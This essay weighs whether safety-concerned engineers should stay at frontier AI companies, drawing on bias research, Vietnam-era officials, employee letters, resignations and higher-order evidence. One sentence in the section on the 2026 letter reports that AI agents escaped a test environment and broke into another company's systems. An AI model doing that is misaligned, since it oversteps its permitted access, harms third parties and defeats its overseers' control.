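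*How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* cites a series of studies in which people felt less responsible for an action when they took it as a group than when they acted alone. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain*, 40 participants took more responsibility for good outcomes than for bad ones, whether they decided alone, with a partner or in a group. The difference was not clear when they had no choice about what to do.

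These results suggest that the engineer could make two mistakes at once. She may remember every argument she won about safety and overrate her contribution to it, while feeling that she shares responsibility for any harm with 5,000 other people. Nobody has tested this on AI employees, but both mistakes would make staying look better.

### Control over a lottery ticket

In *The Illusion of Control* (1975), the psychologist Ellen Langer described experiments in which people treated games of chance as if skill could help them win. In the best-known one, office workers bought lottery tickets for $1. Some chose their own ticket, and others took the one the seller gave them. When the researchers later asked how much they would sell their tickets for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

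Someone may ask a high price for a lottery ticket she picked because she dislikes giving it up, so the price doesn't prove that she thinks the ticket is more likely to win. In *Click'n'Roll*, Filippin and Crosetto (2016) asked people directly how likely they were to win and paid them real money. They found no illusion of control, either when people chose their lottery or when they started the random draw themselves. In *Keeping the Illusion of Control under Control*, Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011) found that people overestimate their control when they have little of it and underestimate it when they have a lot.

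If that pattern holds in companies, a junior engineer is more likely than a chief executive to overrate her influence, and the chief executive may sincerely feel that competitors leave him no choice even when he has considerable choice. Langer's experiments are weaker evidence about AI employees than the research on over-claiming, because lottery players have no control over the result, while the engineer has at least some influence.

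### Officials who stayed during the Vietnam War

James Thomson was an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House until 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, an essay in The Atlantic in April 1968, he tried to explain why officials who doubted the war had done so little to stop it. Part of his answer was what he called the "effectiveness trap". An official who objects too strongly may lose the access that makes him useful, so he gives way on the present question to save his influence for a more important one. When that question comes up, he has the same reason to give way again.

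Some officials did object, but Thomson thought the government had domesticated them. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against escalation. His colleagues encouraged him to act as their in-house devil's advocate and occasionally asked him to state his case. As the war continued to grow, Ball could feel he had fought for what was right, and the others could feel they had heard the other side.

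The economist Albert Hirschman drew on Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about when people leave a failing organisation and when they stay and complain. A customer who dislikes a product can usually escape it by buying another, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. Hirschman thought such officials find it harder to leave as the policy gets worse, because they become more convinced that they must stay to prevent something even worse.

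The engineer can't escape a global catastrophe by resigning either, so Hirschman's argument gives her a real reason to stay. But the argument would apply however badly the company behaved, and it would get stronger as she saw less evidence of her influence.

Thomson had left the government himself, so he had his own decision to defend. The same war also provides a counterexample, an insider who had a great deal of influence. Clark Clifford became defence secretary in March 1968, and within weeks he helped persuade President Johnson to limit the bombing of North Vietnam and to send far fewer extra troops than the roughly 200,000 his generals wanted. But Clifford was an old friend of the president who had just arrived and had supported the war, so his position was different from that of an official who has saved up his objections for years.

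### Multiplying three chances

To change an important decision from inside, the engineer needs a decisive moment to come while she works there. She also has to be in the room, and her view has to change the outcome. Ball was often in the room but rarely changed the outcome. Her influence is therefore roughly

chance of a decisive moment × chance that she is in the room × chance that her view changes the outcome

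Each chance applies only if the earlier conditions are met. Suppose, for illustration, that the true chances are 20, 30 and 10 per cent, which multiply to 0.6 per cent. If an insider overrates each by half, she will estimate 30, 45 and 15 per cent, which multiply to about 2 per cent. Her combined estimate is then about 3.4 times the true figure (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), although none of her separate estimates looks foolish.

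This could change her decision. Suppose the right choice at the decisive moment would lower the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. On the true figures, her presence lowers the risk by 6 in a million, barely more than the 5 in a million or so that her ordinary work added in the earlier example. On her inflated figures, it lowers the risk by 20 in a million, so she appears to do four times as much good as harm. If she also underestimated the harm at 1 in a million, as that example allowed, the good would appear to be 20 times the harm.

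She could also underestimate her influence. If she underrated each chance by a third, she would put the product at about 0.18 per cent, less than a third of the true figure, and might leave a job in which she was useful. The chances also affect each other. If she objects often, she may be more persuasive at the time but less likely to be included next time, which is the problem Thomson described.

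### The argument for working inside

Carlsmith gave one of the fullest public arguments for joining a frontier AI company despite fearing what it builds. He thought such companies are better able than outsiders to study how to control the newest models and publish the results, demonstrate alarming behaviour in models, set standards that rivals copy, and tell governments what they have seen. He considered Anthropic unusually likely to do these things, and thought the benefit outweighed its part in speeding up the AI race. But he was wary of any argument that relied on the company doing them at a severe commercial cost.

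He also imagined the industry without Anthropic and felt worse about that prospect, though he noted that a fair comparison would have to include what the company's staff would be doing instead. He did not think his decision depended on whether the company did more good than harm. He accepted that an employee usually strengthens whatever her employer is already doing, but thought some people's work counteracts it, and named safety researchers he knew as examples.

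Carlsmith also stated the best objection to his job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their specification, in which case he could win every argument about Claude's specification and change very little. If a better specification had only a one in five chance of mattering, an influence of 0.6 per cent would fall to 0.12 per cent. He gave the objection some weight but took the job anyway, partly because he expected to learn a lot.

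80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, has also defended working at these companies. In a reply to a critic, it said that a job there, even outside safety research, could be the best next step for some of its readers, although its own guidance calls for enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Others in the discussion argued that if a worried person refuses the job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it. They thought an organisation's shared beliefs shift when enough of its members keep making a case, and that colleagues find it harder to dismiss a worried engineer than someone whose job is to worry.

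On this argument, it would be easy to find someone who programs as well as the engineer but hard to find someone who would raise the same moral concerns. That could be true, but raising concerns helps only if it changes what someone does, so the argument still depends on the influence she is trying to estimate.

### The argument that good employees don't make a safe company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* starts from the observation that a company that cared only about money would regard bankruptcy and the end of the world as equally bad. Such a company would accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world to avoid the certain loss of a fifth of its market. It could do so even if nearly every employee would prefer the loss. It might have hired people who sincerely underestimate the risk. Or it might replace anyone who objects, so that an employee who can't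 coordinate with her colleagues sees no point in objecting. Or the evidence of danger might be split among teams that seldom talk to each other.

The essay presents these as possibilities and does not claim that they explain how real AI companies behave. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied with his guesses about which ones do. He thought selective hiring was very real, because many people who fear extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and stress often leads those who care most to leave. He doubted that compartmentalizing information had mattered much so far. He also said that people there rarely lose their jobs for caring about extinction, but that the company rewards work that is obviously useful to it, so safety research gets much more support if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure.

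If Gao is right, an insider can have influence but little of the kind she wanted. The engineer might win support for ten safety projects in a row because each also made the model easier to sell, without learning whether she could win support for one that delayed a launch.

Another participant was troubled that employees of many AI companies each think their own company would use its power better than whichever company would replace it. Their beliefs resemble the married couples' claims. If Anthropic's collapse would mainly strengthen OpenAI, and OpenAI's would mainly strengthen Anthropic, the employees of the two companies can't both be right that theirs is the safer one to have in the lead.

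80,000 Hours was replying to Remmelt Ellen, whose post *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) criticizes doing such research at these companies. Ellen argues that safety methods can't keep up with the growing complexity of the models, that the same methods help companies sell the models, that competition pushes companies and their staff towards commercial work, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealists and lobby politicians. The post does little to support its strong technical prediction that safety research can't catch up. The point about methods that serve both safety and sales is harder to answer, and it applies to the engineer's own work on training runs.

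Ellen also thought it misleading to treat the choice as individual. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would notice, while one person's refusal changes almost nothing. The three-chance calculation leaves out this collective effect because it covers only what she can do alone.

### A letter that the leaders signed

In July 2026, employees of several frontier companies tried to act together by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,171 signers by one count. *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI could soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control it. It also said that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, so it asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing the whole field.

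Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI said it agreed with potentially pacing development, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement. Meta declined to comment, and Google had not yet responded. For employees who hoped to influence their employers, this looks like a quick success.

But the signers included Dario Amodei and four of Anthropic's other founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and Meta's chief AI scientist. When a chief executive signs a letter and his company then supports it, nobody can tell whether the staff persuaded the leaders, the leaders encouraged the staff, or both already agreed. The companies also gave up little by supporting the letter, because the signers had asked only for the means to slow down later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination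 to pace automated research* notes that the signers disagreed among themselves. One Google employee who signed thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but still preferred having a plan to panicking.

Altman might have talked about pacing that month even if no employee had signed anything. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

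The letter's clearest effect was probably on the employees. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helped create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. An employee who keeps quiet because she thinks she is alone can now see that more than a thousand colleagues and competitors share at least part of her worry. Many signers were still cautious, and 267 of the 1,134 names, nearly a quarter, were anonymous in a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) captured on 28 July.

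### What OpenAI's staff could and couldn't change

OpenAI's employees had already shown how much influence they had when they acted together. In November 2023 the company's board, which included its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, and he returned within a week. But they were acting in support of the chief executive, and many of them were waiting to sell shares in a tender offer.

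A decisive moment came, Sutskever was in the room, and his vote helped settle the outcome, so he met every condition in the three-chance calculation. But the outcome lasted only five days. An employee estimating her influence should therefore also ask whether a decision would survive the reactions of investors, customers and colleagues.

Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had publicly promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, so they had unusually good reason to expect influence. Both men resigned in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. According to The American Bazaar, Leike wrote that his team had at times struggled to get computing power, and that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time".

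The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, published an open letter. According to The Hill, they argued that as long as governments don't oversee these companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They added that confidentiality agreements let employees raise concerns only with the companies themselves. Engadget reports that they asked the companies not to retaliate against people who speak up, to set up an anonymous way to report risks, to allow open criticism, and to drop agreements that forbid it.

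OpenAI reversed its exit terms only after a journalist exposed them. This suggests that former employees can influence a company through the press in ways they couldn't from inside, at least when the company's position is hard to defend in public. It is much weaker evidence that they can change how fast a company builds new models.

Leike stayed in the industry and went to Anthropic, where he leads safety research. He also signed the 2026 letter. A researcher who can move to a rival can put pressure on his employer in a way Thomson's officials couldn't, since there was only one American government to work for. That pressure is weaker if he thinks every rival is dangerous too.

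### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who did give up on the whole industry, worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he found its efforts sincere. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he concluded that no company could build such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

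In his resignation thread, printed at length in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon tried to explain why his colleagues carry on. He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed the danger. In his view, people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. Their reasoning resembles that of the officials Hirschman describes, who stay to prevent something worse. Coxon thought it took extraordinary confidence to assume that there was no better path.

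Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the fear. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and said the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger stayed, which shows that an Anthropic employee can say alarming things in public and keep his job. That is more freedom than Ball had, but it does not show that speaking out changes what the company builds, since Ball's colleagues also listened to him.

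Far more people read Coxon's post than earlier warnings. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's post in 2024. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", and about a million people saw his post in the first two days. Politicians in both main American parties responded to Coxon within about 48 hours.

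Coxon was less senior than Leike, and his message was much the same. Lichtenberg attributes the difference in attention largely to timing, because the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year. He adds that attention can attract more attention, so the size of an audience is no evidence that a warning is true. If he is right, the effect of a resignation depends heavily on conditions the person resigning doesn't control and may not foresee. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon accepted his departure would not slow the race by itself, so he may have expected less attention than he got.

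Attention is only a first step. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon left the public frightened without telling anyone what to do. Coxon did ask other researchers to take the opportunity to demand different conditions, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models, but neither suggestion gives ordinary readers much to act on.

The most substantial result may have been at Anthropic itself. Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown and promising to admit outside evaluators, which the Los Angeles Times describes as a response to Coxon. But Amodei had signed *Pacing the Frontier* less than two months earlier, so he may have been planning something like it anyway. The newspaper also reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping. Most of that year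 came before the resignation, so the finding can't show that Coxon failed. On the day the company listed its shares in November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and Coxon spoke to protesters outside its headquarters.

Any one worried employee may also be losing influence. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, but that the company has at times struggled to keep its original culture as it has grown. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that the company remained true to its vision of putting safety first.

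### Why leavers and stayers give different answers

Asking only people who resigned, or only people who stayed, would give a misleading estimate of how much influence insiders have. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of a company's 100 safety staff have real influence and 60 have none. Four of the influential staff leave, mostly for ordinary reasons, and 30 of the others leave, many of them frustrated. Influential staff then make up 12 per cent of those who left (4 of 34) and 55 per cent of those who stayed (36 of 66), compared with 40 per cent of the original staff.

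This assumes that people judge their own influence correctly. If those who stay overrate it, as members of groups tend to, their answers will be higher still. Those who leave may underrate what they achieved, because doing so makes resigning easier to justify. But some leave satisfied, including Sharma, who wrote that he had achieved what he hoped to at Anthropic, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*.

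Outsiders see more of insiders' failures than their successes. If an engineer persuades her manager to drop a dangerous experiment, there may be nothing to report, and her contract may forbid her to discuss what happened. When a safety team collapses, newspapers cover it. The public record may make insiders look less effective than they are. But an employee who points to successes she can't describe is asking others to rely on her judgement about something in which she has a stake.

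### A forecast that others could check

Predictions that employees wrote down in advance would be better evidence. At the start of a year, the engineer could list the kinds of decision she hopes to influence and estimate how many will come up, how many she will be present for, and how many will turn out differently because of her. She might expect ten, five and two. At the end of the year, anyone with access to the calendar could check the first two estimates. If only six such decisions came up and she attended two of the meetings, she would already know she had overrated her position.

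It is harder to establish whether she changed the outcome, because nobody can see what would have happened without her. Before and after hearing her, her manager could write down what he intends to do. If he planned to launch a model, then delays it and cites her argument as the reason, that is reasonable evidence of influence. If he had already decided to delay, she can't claim credit even though she got what she wanted. This method would miss some of her influence if he anticipated her objections and changed his plan before the meeting. He might also flatter her, so someone who doesn't work for either of them should compare the two notes.

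Her list, like a record of her past advice, should include decisions that could cost the company money. She should also record what her ordinary work contributed to making models more powerful. Before claiming a share of any success, she could estimate her colleagues' shares, a step that reduced over-claiming in the student teams.

One year would give only a rough answer. If she has a 10 per cent chance of changing each decision and attends five meetings, there is a 59 per cent chance that she will change none. A group of 50 employees who pooled their forecasts would learn much more, and would also find out whether several of them were claiming the same success.

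No employee of a frontier AI company appears to have published a forecast like this together with its result. Carlsmith's post comes closest. Before he started work at Anthropic, he described what he hoped to do there and why he might fail, but he didn't estimate how likely he was to change anything, so nobody can score the post as a forecast. He wrote that if he came to think the move was a mistake, he hoped to admit it and leave, but he set no date for deciding.

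## How far a suspected bias should lower confidence in a moral judgement

Suppose the engineer has thought hard about her job and concluded that it is justified. She can't find a fault in her argument, but she knows that people with money at stake often think they have good arguments. She has to decide how much that should lower her confidence.

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

Plato argued that philosophers are the people most likely to have true courage. In *Bias* (2022), the philosopher Thomas Kelly notes that we naturally suspect Plato of bias, although Plato gave a complicated argument for his view. Refuting that argument would require finding a false premise or a faulty step, and pointing out that Plato was a philosopher does neither.

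The same goes for the engineer's reasons. If her company's safety research makes rival models less dangerous, it does so whether or not she owns shares. Even if a critic is right that she believes this only because of the money, her belief could still be true.

Her shares are therefore evidence about how well she judges the danger of AI, not about the danger itself. That evidence matters to anyone who relies on her judgement, including herself.

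### Evidence about one's own reasoning

Philosophers call such evidence higher-order because it concerns the reliability of someone's reasoning, not the question she is reasoning about. In *Higher-Order Evidence*, David Christensen (2010) gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a treatment and then learns from a nurse that he has been awake for 36 hours. The patient's symptoms haven't changed, but the doctor should be less sure of his diagnosis until he has rechecked it.

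In another of Christensen's examples, a man solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong while feeling perfectly normal. Christensen thinks the man should lose confidence even if he is one of the other 20 per cent and his proof is flawless, because people whom the drug has affected are just as certain that they can see the answer. To some extent, the man has to set aside, or "bracket", good reasons.

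A friend who hasn't taken the drug can check the same proof and give it full weight. Similarly, an outsider who can check the engineer's argument for herself doesn't need to discount it because of the shares. The engineer does, because she is relying on her own sense that the argument is sound.

The doctor can recheck his work after sleeping, but the engineer will still own her shares when she rechecks hers. Rechecking her reasoning may also miss a problem with her evidence. Ye points out in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism* that doctors who are bad at collecting evidence will often give a wrong diagnosis even if they reason well from the evidence they have. Similarly, the engineer could reason faultlessly from a reading list that mostly favours her company and still reach the wrong conclusion.

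Only part of her position counts against her. The philosopher Joshua Schechter asks whether people should doubt a belief when they learn that an irrelevant factor helped cause it, one that bears on neither the belief's truth nor their evidence. Her shares are such a factor, but her job isn't, because it has also given her information that outsiders lack.

### How much a biased verdict is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is an even chance that the job is justified. An unbiased judge concludes "justified" 90 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. Her conclusion raises the chance that the job is justified to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2), or 82 per cent. A biased judge reaches the same conclusion 95 per cent of the time when it is true and 60 per cent when it is false. Her conclusion raises the chance to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.6), or 61 per cent. It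 is weaker evidence because she would often have reached it even if it were false.

The bias weakens the evidence but does not reverse it. Even a judge who always concluded "justified" would leave the chance that the job is justified at 50 per cent. The verdict would count against the job only if a judge reached it more often when it was false than when it was true. *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (Egan and Elga, 2005) distinguishes an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. The experiments on paid advisers suggest that a stake makes people less reliable, not anti-reliable. In the urn game, advisers' average beliefs still moved in the right direction, though not far enough.

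An unwelcome conclusion from the biased judge is much more informative than a welcome one. She concludes "not justified" 5 per cent of the time when the job is justified and 40 per cent of the time when it isn't, so this verdict lowers the chance that the job is justified to 11 per cent. The same verdict from the unbiased judge, whose rates are 10 and 80 per cent, also lowers it to 11 per cent.

The starting estimate matters too. If the engineer had put the chance that the job was justified at 30 per cent before she thought it through, a verdict of "justified" from biased reasoning would raise it only to 40 per cent, while the same verdict from unbiased reasoning would raise it to 66 per cent. She could accept that her reasoning is some evidence and still think the job is probably not justified.

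### Whether good reasons keep their force

This calculation treats the engineer's verdict like a thermometer reading and leaves out her reasons for it. Philosophers disagree about whether she may count those reasons too. When Christensen asked people how confident the man with the drugged coffee should be, their answers ranged from 20 per cent or less to full confidence.

A similar dispute concerns disagreement between equally capable people. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) discusses an example in which two people, Right and Wrong, share evidence that supports a 20 per cent chance that some claim is true. Right concludes 20 per cent and Wrong concludes 80. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, which holds that people should give the conclusions of equally good judges the same weight as their own. On one version of this view, Right and Wrong should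 both settle on 50. Kelly (2010), in *Peer disagreement and higher-order evidence*, objects that this leaves out what the evidence supports. He argues that the two opinions cancel out but the original evidence still favours 20 per cent, so the answer should be below 50.

Christensen worries that such reasoning can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 and the other $45. It would be absurd for the first to conclude that her friend made the mistake this time because the answer is $43. Christensen thinks she should judge her friend's reliability without relying on her own disputed calculation. But he notes that people who reject this strict rule can still accept that she should discount her own reasoning somewhat. Many philosophers on both sides could therefore agree that the engineer should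 lose some confidence, but disagree about how much.

In *Bias*, Kelly considers opponents who accuse each other of bias. According to a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks the one who is actually unbiased is generally in a stronger position to resist doubt. The reviewer replies with the example of Truenorth, a man who has an inborn sense of direction but no evidence that he has it. Truenorth always points north when blindfolded, but the reviewer thinks he is no more rational in trusting himself than someone who guesses correctly.

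Kelly is probably right that an unbiased employee is more likely to reach the truth, but this is little help to the engineer, because a biased employee who read his argument would also conclude that she was the unbiased one. Kelly suspects that "the rich get richer", meaning that people with accurate views on a subject are better at choosing whom to trust about it, while people with biased views choose badly and go further wrong. He acknowledges in *In Defense of Bias* (2025) that the credibility of his claims depends partly on further empirical research.

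The engineer's reasons are also much weaker than a logical proof, because they rest on four rough estimates that an informed person could easily change by a third. She is more justified in relying on her reasons when someone else could check each step, as with a calculation in a safety test. For her overall verdict on the job, the evidence about her reliability should count for more.

### Correcting too much

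Adam Elga (2003), in *On overrating oneself... and knowing it*, compares a person who learns of a common bias to a pilot who learns that altimeters tend to read too high. The pilot should lower his estimate of his altitude even though he has learned only about altimeters in general. Elga also rejects the excuse that the studies tested other kinds of people, because researchers have found that managers and college professors overrate themselves too.

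The engineer could make the same excuse, but researchers have found related biases in groups as different as debaters and forensic experts, so she has good reason to think she is susceptible. She has much less basis for estimating how large her own bias is.

If the pilot overcorrects, he flies higher than he needs to, which is usually the safer mistake. For the engineer, neither mistake is obviously safer. If her work lowers the risk from AI and she resigns because she distrusts her reasons, other people could be worse off. She may even correct in the wrong direction, if it suits her to believe that the danger is grave and her work is essential.

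She could also correct for the same suspected bias twice. Suppose she has already examined her argument more harshly because she would profit from its conclusion. If that scrutiny offset her bias, the unbiased judge's figures may describe her better than the biased judge's, and lowering her confidence again would be a mistake.

Other people may also overcorrect for her bias. Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, cites research showing that people sometimes overestimate how biased others are. He also argues that identifying something that tends to bias people isn't enough, because something else may counteract it. In an example he borrows from Christensen, a father praises his son's performance at a school music contest. A listener would normally discount the father's opinion, but might have no reason to if the father were a professional contest judge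 with special training in avoiding favouritism. The engineer's critics should likewise consider whether she has a record of giving advice that went against her interests.

### Judging how biased one is

The engineer's estimate of her own bias could be biased too, and so could her estimate of that bias, and so on. Psychologists face a version of this problem. In *Self-reflexive cognitive bias*, Mugg and Khalidi (2021) ask whether researchers who report that people have biases might have the same biases themselves, and how that should affect their confidence in their results.

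The earlier example suggests that this regress need not be disastrous. If the engineer thinks there is an even chance that she is the biased judge, her verdict should leave her 70 per cent confident that the job is justified. If she puts that chance at 20 per cent, her confidence should be 76 per cent, and if she puts it at 80 per cent, it should be 64. Even a mistake as large as confusing 20 per cent with 80 therefore changes the result by about 12 percentage points, and no mistake about the chance that she is biased can move it outside the range from 61 to 82. She could also be wrong about how badly a biased judge performs, but even a worthless verdict would only return her to the 50 per cent she started with.

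An outside check would help more than further self-examination. Ballantyne imagines a pilot who may be short of oxygen at high altitude. Lack of oxygen can ruin her reasoning while she still feels clear-headed, so she needs an oxygen detector rather than a second look at her calculations. He cites an experiment in which two scientists planned to spend an hour in a low-pressure chamber. Onlookers saw that the scientists had turned blue and could hardly stand, so they turned a tap to let the air back in. The notes from inside the chamber include a barely legible complaint about this.

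The engineer can't rely on introspection to detect her bias, because a sincere bias leaves little for her to notice. Comparing her judgements with those of reviewers who don't know which company built a model is a better check, though an imperfect one.

Ballantyne also doubts remedies that people apply to themselves. He cites psychologists' warning that the harder people try to think of opposing arguments, the more they often convince themselves that they were right. Listing their weaknesses did help the students in the motorcycle case, so the method can work, but the engineer shouldn't treat making a list as proof that she is unbiased.

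Even if the engineer settles on a correction, she may not stick to it. Elga found that he rated himself lower only while he was thinking about the research, and went back to his old opinion when he had to make dinner or write a paper. She might decide on Sunday evening that there is a 61 per cent chance her job is justified, then work all week as if the chance were 82 per cent.

### Learning from people who aren't neutral

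Ballantyne warns that people who dismiss their opponents as biased may have to dismiss themselves for the same reason. If the engineer dismisses a critic because his donors are worried about AI, she can't also ignore how her shares might bias her own judgement. If nearly every informed critic has something at stake, she may never find a neutral judge.

She can still learn from people whose biases differ. Suppose the critic's bias is equal and opposite to the engineer's, so that he concludes "not justified" 95 per cent of the time when that is true and 60 per cent of the time when it is false. The table is based on even odds and the assumption that people's conclusions are independent except for the influence of the truth.

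| Who has given a verdict | Chance that the job is justified |
|---|---|
| The engineer says it is justified | 61% |
| She and two equally biased colleagues say it is | 80% |
| One unbiased judge says it is | 82% |
| The engineer says it is, and an unbiased judge agrees | 88% |
| The engineer says it is, and an unbiased judge disagrees | 17% |
| The engineer says it is, and the biased critic disagrees | 50% |
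| The engineer says it is, and the biased critic agrees | 93% |

On these figures, the opinions of three biased employees together count for slightly less than the opinion of one unbiased judge. In practice they probably count for even less, because colleagues read the same documents and discuss them with each other. The engineer might learn most from a critic who has a reason to condemn her job but doesn't. If she can't find anyone neutral, she can look for points that critics concede to the companies and dangers that insiders admit.

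If she gives more weight to disinterested opinion, she should ask people separately and without telling them her own view. Otherwise, their answers may partly repeat hers.

But disinterested people may know less. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) points out that the person with more at stake is often better informed, as an immigrant may be about immigration policy. Suppose an outsider knows so little about AI companies that she concludes "justified" 60 per cent of the time when that is true and 40 per cent of the time when it is false. Her verdict raises the chance that the choice is justified from 50 to 60 per cent, so it is no more informative than the biased engineer's.

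Expertise doesn't guarantee a trustworthy judgement either. As *A Bayesian Solution to Hallsson's Puzzle* points out, we would normally trust able people more, but they are also more prone to motivated reasoning about politics, which is a reason to discount what they say. The engineer could partly avoid the problem by supplying the facts and letting outsiders weigh them, although she might still choose facts that favour her.

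### When other people bear the risk

Christensen varies the example of the drugged coffee so that the man is calculating a dose for a critically ill patient. He would be wrong to write the prescription without asking someone else to confirm the dose. The danger to the patient means that he needs to be surer before he acts, although it doesn't make his arithmetic less likely to be correct.

The same reasoning gives the engineer a rough standard. Suppose her staying does other people an amount of good B if the job is justified and an amount of harm H if it isn't. If p is the chance that it is justified, staying does more good than harm on average when

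p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H/(B + H)

If the harm and the good are equally large, she needs p to be above 50 per cent, and her own verdict, at 61 per cent, is enough. If the harm is three times the good, she needs 75 per cent, which an unbiased judge's verdict would reach but hers does not. If the harm is ten times the good, she needs 91 per cent, and neither verdict is enough.

Her pay is not part of B, because if it were, a bigger grant of shares would entitle her to take bigger risks with other people's lives.

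High stakes for others therefore justify a stricter standard if wrongly staying would do more harm (H) than rightly staying would do good (B). This may not be true of her job, because if her work could help prevent a catastrophe, B may be as large as H. Requiring near-certainty before she stays would then be as reckless as requiring no certainty at all. Her shares could also bias her estimates of B and H.

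The case for getting a second opinion is much clearer than the case for resigning. If the standard is 75 per cent, her own verdict is not enough, but an unbiased judge who agreed would raise the chance that she is right to 88 per cent, and one who disagreed would lower it to 17. Either answer would settle what she should do. Asking might take a few evenings of someone's time, which is very little compared with the harm she could do by wrongly staying or leaving.
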